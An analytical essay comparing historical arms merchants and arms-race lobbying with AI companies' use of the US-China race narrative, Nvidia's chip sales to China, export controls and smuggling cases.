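According to a New Yorker investigation, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials from 2017 onwards that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when the officials asked for his source, he replied "I've heard things". One official looked into the claim and concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

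If this account is accurate, it is a clear case of threat inflation. China did publish an ambitious AI plan in 2017, but a public target for 2030 is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. The account is weaker evidence of influence, because the officials looked for confirmation, found none and discounted the claim, which is roughly what Captain Jackson had wanted to do with Mulliner's first letter.

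On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It directed readers to a five-point plan. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the plan called for the government to invest more in AI and change its priorities for the money. Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, so it had an obvious interest in such spending. Wang's letter, *Win the AI War*, was milder than the advertisement's headline. It also asked federal agencies to identify where AI might need new regulation, and the national standards institute to develop ways of testing AI systems. Wang told Albergotti that he was responding to a White House that already planned to support new technology aggressively and was asking industry for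 ideas, so the advertisement is poor evidence that Scale created the government's enthusiasm.

OpenAI used the rivalry more systematically in March 2025, in its proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan. It opened by saying that American AI was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2017 Chinese plan also set a target for 2030, but for AI in general. Because OpenAI put the date in the same sentence as AGI, a reader could easily conclude that Beijing had set a deadline for AGI.

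Transformer reports that the submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. It also urged the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). OpenAI would have gained from a ban on a competitor's products, or from free use of copyrighted text, even if there were no race. But its statement that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing" was reasonable given DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese model released two months earlier.

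Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different kind of argument that doesn't require China to be racing already. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. The argument is that AI systems will at some point do most AI research. A country that reaches this point slightly ahead of its rival will then improve its AI faster, so its lead will keep growing. It can use its AI to design weapons and defences that leave the rival helpless, perhaps even a nuclear-armed one. A lead of a few months could therefore decide who dominates the world.

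In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei concluded that a group of democracies should scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for supporting democracy. He later wrote that American and allied companies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". Anthropic had also used the idea of an unassailable lead to raise money. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Using the idea to raise money gave Anthropic a commercial reason to keep making the argument, but it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, since someone who believed the doctrine would naturally tell investors and governments about it.

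Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, was more alarming. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, without claiming that it already had. He also argued that a comfortable American lead would be good for safety, because the United States could give up part of it to spend more time making superintelligence controllable.

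Rendall and colleagues object that this plan relies on several optimistic assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accept American terms or be disarmed without intolerable harm. Washington would also have to care enough about safety to devote its lead to it, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These investments suggest that he believes his forecast, but they also mean that he profits if governments and companies act on it.

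Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Most of the essay is a case for giving everybody a personal superintelligence, but he also argued that even a two-month lead is so valuable that the country must "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He wanted faster construction of data centres and power plants, fewer restrictions on training data, and continued export controls on chips, and he warned against any policy that delayed American model releases "even by a month". These policies would all suit Meta. But he opposed restricting foreign open-source models, which OpenAI, also citing China, had asked the government to consider.

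He wrote, incorrectly, that countries like China are bringing more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online every other week. That would be at least 26 gigawatts a year, and China's entire nuclear fleet had a capacity of only about 60 gigawatts in 2025. His general point still holds, because China is building power stations of all kinds very quickly.

Zuckerberg's argument also contains a tension. He wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, and critics of the race metaphor writing in Lawfare cite the same copying as a reason to doubt that AI competition has a finish line. If they are right, a lead is worth a great deal of money but won't last. Zuckerberg thought that AI systems able to improve themselves might change this, so he returns to something like the dominance doctrine.

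### China's plans and computing power

The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. A government committed to reaching AGI first would probably give it a prominent place in its main planning documents. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

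The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu thinks the cautious wording shows that Beijing hasn't chosen an approach. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology useful in many industries more than a single decisive invention. Still, Beijing would have had no reason to include even this commitment if it were indifferent to AGI.

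Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. They saw no major investment in a Manhattan-type project, and reported that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was close. Some of those advisers may have changed their minds, given how much AI has improved since. But Rendall and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in October 2026, sensibly adding the qualification "at any rate in public".

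A secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan, so it helps to look at who controls the chips. Liu considers central control of the country's computing power a necessary condition for a serious state-led AGI effort, and notes that the government has made no concerted move to establish it. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. Liu quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres to create AGI, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Chan attributes the Chinese companies' priorities both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policies.

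Wang once warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant government budgets, but the comparison is badly misleading for the companies that train the largest models. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, a prominent Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total.

These gaps are strong evidence against the claim that China is about to overtake the United States in raw computing power, but much weaker evidence about what China wants. A government would have few giant data centres whether it had no interest in AGI or wanted AGI and couldn't get the chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has complained that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips, according to a quotation in IT Brief New Zealand. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu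 that China's emphasis on practical uses fits strengths such as its industrial base and abundant data from particular sectors. If so, that emphasis could change when China's chip supply changes.

There is good evidence of a serious rivalry in AI more broadly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a Chinese national effort that combines state industrial policy with leading companies, a large scientific workforce and a huge home market. DeepSeek trained the models that startled US policymakers on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they are pursuing it.

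Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in a 2026 lecture that there are several AI races, and that the United States looks meaningfully ahead in some while China is close behind or in front in others. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) also rejects the idea of a single race, but stresses that AI already matters strategically, for example in autonomous targeting. Both analysts give American officials good reasons to worry about Chinese AI, but neither supports the idea that Beijing has bet on reaching AGI first.

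### Whether the companies persuaded Washington

American officials had their own reasons to worry, including the Chinese plan of 2017. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. President Biden's administration imposed broad controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release.

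But the commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Liu describes it as "stacked with industry insiders". Mulliner was an outsider trying to influence the Admiralty, whereas Schmidt and his colleagues were writing official advice, which makes it much harder to separate the government's opinion from the industry's.

According to a WIRED report that Liu cites, the key work on the chip controls traces back to a few people who had overlapped at a research institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and in the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes, funded CSET and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It had also made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, but a foundation doesn't profit from an arms race, so its influence fits the merchants-of-death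 thesis badly.

The Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 are better evidence that companies shaped the debate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of these hearings, finds that industry witnesses first linked the free development of AI with the protection of American values, and that several senators then made the same link. One witness warned senators against adopting "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. This order suggests that the witnesses influenced the senators, but senators usually respond to witnesses at hearings, and they may have distrusted China's system long before.

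Politicians in both parties use the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying that "we want to win against China". Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, though he also asked for safeguards. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that it's an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, the companies were often using an argument that already worked on politicians, so they would have had less need to create the fear behind it.

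Aschenbrenner's essay had a more traceable effect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits it with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence to a mainstream audience, after years of discussion in Silicon Valley. Within six months of the essay's publication, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission may have reached this idea by another route, and its recommendation did not itself create a programme, but few company statements match an official document so closely.

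OpenAI's 2025 submission is much harder to credit with a result. The AI Action Plan that followed in July was titled "Winning the Race" and included several things OpenAI wanted, such as fewer regulatory barriers and faster data centre construction. But OpenAI was asking the government to go further in a direction it had already chosen. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office and commissioned the plan three days later through an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House (2025) also received more than 10,000 comments, many presumably from companies and trade groups with similar requests.

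Washington has also acted against some of its largest technology companies. The chip controls cost Nvidia sales in China, and the company called export controls "misguided". A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted tightening them, while Anthropic wanted them tighter. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how Trump's administration later loosened the controls, to the annoyance of many national security experts. Each policy had one prominent AI company in favour and another against. Some company would therefore have got its way whatever the government did, so a company getting its way is very weak evidence of influence.

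The change of policy suggests that appointments may matter more than the race narrative, since a company whose former executives make policy has less need to persuade people through newspaper advertisements. Trump's advisers talked about winning the race at least as much as Biden's had, but some of them rejected the narrative's main premise, that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", a judgment that looks much weaker after the progress of 2026. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another senior appointee, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

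AI companies have an advantage that Mulliner lacked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the companies that build the best models hold most of the knowledge of what those models can do. Officials who want to know how near AGI is therefore have to rely heavily on them. The companies know much less about Beijing's intentions, which intelligence agencies can investigate themselves. So the companies' warnings are probably most influential when they are about the technology, and a government that believes AGI is close and decisive will find even a cautious China frightening. On the whole, the companies seem to have done more to decide which policies the rivalry would justify than to create it.

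Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the narrative probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. It is rarely possible to tell from the public record who is sincere. Altman's reported failure to name a source counts against him, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner set out their reasoning at length, which allowed others to challenge it. Sincerity affects how much blame a promoter deserves, but a government that acts on a false claim will build just as much whether or not the promoter believed it.

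### How a warning could start a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the narrative will become a self-fulfilling prophecy, through the same mechanism as in Richardson's equations. Even if China isn't racing to AGI now, Chinese leaders who hear that America intends to dominate the world through AI may decide that they have to race. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) includes the argument that this makes the framing's accuracy less important than its effect on what governments do. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which harsher American controls drive a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

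There is little direct evidence that the narrative has changed Chinese policy. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it shows how the narrative could weaken the people in Beijing who favour restraint. The chip controls have surely affected Chinese companies more than any slogan has. The narrative has not ruled out diplomacy either. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks about AI.

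People who warn about China can reply that silence is dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but list being overtaken by a rival among the real risks of an AI race. If the dominance doctrine is even partly right, the United States might have only months to respond once China changed course, and it would be reckless to wait for the change to appear in a Chinese planning document. An American company with good evidence of a Chinese AGI programme ought to report it, even if the company stood to gain.

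The reply is weaker against Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who don't ask for silence. They accept that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now, and they want American policy to rest on a more accurate picture of what China is doing. Both sides of the argument should therefore want early warning of a real Chinese race to AGI. Given Liu's point about central control of computing power, one possible sign would be Beijing gathering scarce AI chips from rival companies into one programme, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

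## Selling to both sides: from Nordenfelt's submarines to AI chips

An arms maker that sells to one country gives that country's rivals a reason to buy, and is often well placed to supply them too. The most famous example is the four steam-powered submarines that the Swedish industrialist Thorsten Nordenfelt built in the 1880s for Greece, the Ottoman Empire and Russia. Writers on the arms trade usually credit the sales to Basil Zaharoff, who was then Nordenfelt's agent and later worked for Vickers.

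### Nordenfelt's submarines

The usual story of Zaharoff's submarine sales overstates the number of boats sold to Russia. In it, he sold one submarine to Greece on easy terms, warned the Turks about the Greek boat and sold them two, then warned the Russians about the Turkish boats and sold them two more. The University of Melbourne's *Nordenfelt Class Submarines* lists only four boats, of which two went to the Ottoman navy and one was meant for Russia.

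None of the three customers got much for its money. The Greek boat was hard to control and could not stay underwater for more than five minutes, according to Greek War Equipment's *(1886-1901) Nordenfelt I* (2009), which finds no record of it ever firing a torpedo. The crew had to shut down the engine to dive, so they could have fired one only on the surface.

Covert Shores' *Nordenfelt submarines* traces the two Ottoman boats to different English yards, one at Barrow and the other a steam-launch builder in Chertsey. The yards shipped them in pieces to Constantinople, where the Ottoman navy's shipyard assembled them. The Sultan paid about £22,000, according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, and the second boat never received its torpedo tubes. The other was the first submarine to fire a torpedo while submerged, but it was unstable underwater. The Russian boat ran aground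 off Jutland on its delivery voyage and never reached its customer.

Zaharoff's warnings are the part of the story with the least evidence, though he may well have mentioned the Greek submarine in Constantinople, as any competent salesman would have. Both of the later buyers also had other reasons to be interested. Naval officers of the time thought submarines suited to defending harbours and breaking blockades, which appealed to the Ottoman Empire, with its long coasts and weak fleet. Russia had already built about fifty small pedal-driven submarines by the early 1880s, so it did not need a Turkish threat to become interested in them.

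The sales also did not start a lasting arms race. Greece did not receive another submarine until 1912. In Richardson's equations, a single delivery has a small effect that fades. The effect of these deliveries should have faded faster than most, because the boats dived so badly that anyone who watched them would have stopped seeing them as a threat.

### Rivals who bought from the same firms

The letters the Nye Committee collected are much better evidence than the Zaharoff stories, because sellers wrote them at the time. In the late 1920s Electric Boat built four submarines for Peru and Vickers built three for Chile, which had taken territory from Peru in a war about forty years earlier. The two companies were licensing partners as well as competitors. In 1928 Lawrence Spear, a vice-president of Electric Boat, complained to Charles Craven of Vickers about "the pernicious activities of our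 State Department". American diplomats had persuaded Peru and Chile to restore relations, and Spear had heard that Peru's arms orders would wait until the next year.

The letter shows unusually plainly that an arms executive thought peace between two countries was bad for business. It doesn't show that either company had made the quarrel worse, though. The State Department wanted a settlement, Spear could only complain about it, and Peru and Chile settled their border in 1929.

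Boeing's sale of ten planes to Canton comes closer to showing the whole chain. The agent called it a stimulant to sales at Nanking, but he may have exaggerated because he wanted the company to value his Canton deal. Nanking was also fighting or preparing to fight several opponents and would have bought aircraft from somebody. Still, Boeing was at least prepared to sell to one side in order to sell to the other.

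Imperial Chemical Industries admitted to the Royal Commission that it had supplied both Japan and China during their conflict. It didn't need to stimulate demand, because two countries that are already fighting will buy what they can get. Such sales can help to prolong a war but can't explain why it began.

A company could also supply a rival without shipping anything, by licensing a design, and Germany's wartime submarines had used Electric Boat's patents. An embargo can stop further arms deliveries, but foreign engineers will still know how to use a design they already have.

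It is hard to measure whether arms sales cause wars, because governments buy more weapons when they expect to fight. Oliver Pamp and colleagues tried to account for this in *The build-up of coercive capacities* (2018), a statistical study of arms imports and civil conflict. They concluded that imported weapons made civil conflict significantly more likely to break out in countries where conditions already favoured it, but were not a general cause. This fits the weak form of the merchants-of-death thesis much better than the strong form. The study is only indirect evidence about arms races, because it covers wars within countries and includes weapons that governments supplied for political reasons.

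### American controls and Nvidia's Chinese chips

Nvidia is the closest modern equivalent to an arms maker that sells to both sides. American AI companies depend on its chips, and for four years it has tried to sell their Chinese competitors as much as the US government would allow. The government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia twice responded to a new limit by designing a chip that fell just within it.

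| When | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100 and H100 | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly |
| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less computing power |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | H20 sales to China stopped |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it |
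| December 2025 and January 2026 | Agreed to license the far more powerful H200 | Ten Chinese companies won American approval, but Beijing limited imports |
| November 2026 | Restricted rented computing and exports to five more countries | Data centres already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue |

The H800 and H20 were legal products, and a government that sets a numerical limit should expect companies to design chips that fall just within it. But these chips made the controls weaker than officials had intended, at least until they changed the limit.

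The H200 decision went further, because Nvidia had not cut that chip down for China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. It also followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and trade negotiations in which Trump could offer chips. Either the lobbying or the diplomacy could explain the decision, and both may have contributed. The arrangement also benefited the US government directly, by routing the Taiwanese-made chips through the United States on their way to China so that Washington could collect a 25 percent tariff.

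Some officials then seem to have been at least as keen on the sales as the company. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that grants export licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that he had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Nye Committee similarly found in the 1930s that the War and Commerce Departments had helped American arms makers sell abroad.

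### Approved chips and delivered chips

The best figures on licences come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed on 19 November 2026 that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The chips came from Nvidia and its smaller American competitor AMD. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 and lists some of the buyers, including Tencent with approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

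Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. Beijing began to admit some H200s case by case in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

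American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington had already allowed the export of those 600,000 chips to China. Only the Chinese government was keeping them out of mainland data centres, and it could let them in at any time.

Colette Kress, then briefly running Nvidia, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. The chips brought in about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter.

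That figure understates what China could be worth to the company. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500, which American rules allow. At the sticker price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, or about 30 percent of a quarter's revenue. Some may never turn into sales, but they give Nvidia a strong reason to keep the Chinese market open.

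Vickers and Krupp sold abroad to keep expensive plant and skilled workers busy between bursts of home orders. Nvidia, by contrast, wants Chinese sales in order to grow, and could survive comfortably without them. Its revenue had doubled in a year, and it doesn't own the factories that make its chips.

### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

Chips also reach China illegally. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump announced the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China.

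Nvidia had long played down chip smuggling. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed this as "tall tales". Huang said that May that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also testified that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, which could be consistent with his earlier statement if he learned of it later that year.

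The senators mostly wanted to know about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire (2026) sets out its history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. About three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. The purchases needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

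Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US restrictions. US rules did not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so later, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing this. This describes what the company believed and leaves open whether it should have known better. Huang had also had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he had not thought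 she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and favours strict controls, calls the affair at a minimum "a massive compliance failure". The facts he lists are warning signs, and a careful seller would have asked where a company with $5.7 million was getting billions. But the hearing did not establish how many chips Megaspeed received or how many went to China, which he considers the most important question. Without that number, nobody can say how much difference smuggling has made to Chinese AI.

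A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could also legally pay a data centre in Malaysia for the use of thousands of them. The Nye Committee had complained that manufacturing licences let arms companies get round embargoes in much the same way.

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly 750 H200s, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator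 can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked buildings.

The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and Trump's officials declined to enforce. Sales of the H200 to China remain legal with a licence. McGuire expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year, including one that would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

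### Dependence or assistance

Huang defends selling to China in terms of national interest. In his Senate statement he said that America "must win the global AI competition" and that it would do best if the world's AI infrastructure ran on American technology. He also said that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. He had told an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang is therefore using the race with China as a reason to supply China, an argument that no interwar arms maker seems to have tried so confidently.

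David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that if Washington kept Nvidia out of China, it would hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips. Huawei could then use the revenue to improve its products and compete abroad. On this view, it is better to sell chips somewhat behind the best to China, so that Chinese developers keep writing programs for Nvidia's software and have less reason to help Huawei catch up.

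Opponents of the sales think the chips themselves matter more than which software their users are accustomed to. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overdone, since the chips also have civilian uses, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Training a leading model takes many advanced chips, and China can't yet make enough of them, so each one it imports helps it build models that could serve its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips, just as Nvidia would benefit if they had more.

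Sir Maurice Hankey also saw advantages in selling to a future enemy, but British officials of his day valued exports mainly because they kept shipyard workers in practice. That argument applies only weakly to Nvidia, because American orders already take up most of what it can supply. If manufacturing capacity is short, selling a chip to China may even make an American company wait for one.

Nvidia's argument depends instead on sales keeping the customer dependent, but chips keep working after the seller and buyer fall out. Washington could stop later deliveries, and Nvidia could withhold software updates, but a Chinese company could keep using its existing H200s for years. Renting would give more leverage, because a data centre can cut off a tenant within hours, although the tenant would keep any model it had finished training. The November rule restricts renting as well as selling, which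 suggests that its drafters cared more about denying China computing power than about keeping it dependent.

Beijing's behaviour gives some support to both sides. Its officials evidently agree with Huang that buying American chips creates dependence, because they have held back hundreds of thousands of H200s that Chinese companies wanted. But this also means they won't let the dependence grow large enough to be much use to Washington. Chinese officials reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, and wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors. Under that plan, China would import chips where its own are weakest and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic makers. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

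Prices on China's unofficial market support the case for tighter controls. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) there, about three times as much as a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers wouldn't pay this much if Huawei offered an adequate substitute, so extra chips would have given Chinese developers something they badly lacked.

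### Whether selling or refusing speeds China up

Refusing to sell can also speed up a rival's efforts, and Huawei has made progress under the controls. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. James says domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by the time H200s began to arrive. If Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022, fewer would have gone to the trouble of switching to Huawei's.

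However, China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its 2015 industrial plan, seven years before the American controls. It later restricted imports of H200 chips after Washington agreed to their sale. A government that turns down chips to protect its own industry will probably keep supporting it whatever Washington does. More American sales in 2026 would therefore have done little to slow Huawei, but would have given Chinese developers more computing power immediately. Huawei is also still far behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

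This evidence supports the claim that sales help China's AI effort more than the claim that they hold it back. The licensed sales have had a modest effect so far, mostly because Beijing itself has limited them.

Nvidia's sales matter more than those of any single interwar firm because its chips are harder to replace. If Vickers had refused to supply Chile, a French, Italian or American yard would gladly have taken the order. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have no supplier of equal quality, and AMD, the nearest alternative, is subject to the same American rules. The US government can therefore deprive them of chips of that quality, at least until Huawei catches up.

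The chips' purpose is harder to establish than that of a submarine, which has only one use. BYD may want its 4,000 chips for driver assistance, and Tencent may want most of its 150,000 for games, advertising and chatbots. The House committee emphasises that the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that any particular chip went to military work. The Nye Committee faced the same problem with the aircraft engines that United Aircraft sold to Germany. Those were easier to judge because an inspector could see what kind of plane they ended up in, whereas the same H200s can train a shopping assistant one month and a targeting system the next.

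The largest difference is in how the rival reacts. Boeing expected Nanking to answer Canton's ten planes by ordering planes of its own, and hoped to profit from that. When members of Congress learned how many chips BIS had approved for China, they demanded tighter controls. No one has shown that American companies or agencies bought more chips because Chinese companies had bought some. Those buyers were already spending as fast as they could build. Nvidia's sales may have made China a stronger competitor, which may in time frighten Washington into spending more, but so far the American reaction has cost Nvidia business.

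## Opposing limits: from the Geneva conferences to AI regulation

Export controls restrict what a company may sell abroad, but a treaty limiting armaments can also reduce its orders from its own government. In the summer of 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers and smaller warships. Three American shipbuilders secretly paid a lobbyist, William B. Shearer, to attend. The conference failed, and Shearer claimed credit.

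### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

Shearer appeared in Washington in 1924 as a self-styled naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* describes a loud, quick-tempered man who pressed Congress for the biggest possible fleet and warned it about British imperialism. He went to court to stop the navy from sinking a battleship that an earlier treaty required it to give up, and later admitted the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst had paid for the case.

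His employers were Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and American Brown Boveri, which owned New York Shipbuilding. According to a Bethlehem letter published with Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), shipbuilders first hired him in December 1926, for $7,500, to promote American merchant shipping. The following spring they agreed to pay him $25,000 to go to Geneva. Bethlehem paid a third of each fee.

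The companies had an obvious interest in the outcome. According to the *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), by the U.S. Senate's Nye Committee, the navy had given them $53,744,000 of work a few months before the conference opened. They made profits of 25 to 37 percent on that year's cruisers. The committee's belief that a successful conference would have cut these orders substantially is doubtful. A compromise that the British and Japanese worked out in July would have allowed the United States twelve heavy cruisers, and Shearer later counted only eight under construction. An agreement would probably have threatened the orders the companies hoped to win next more than the ones they already had.

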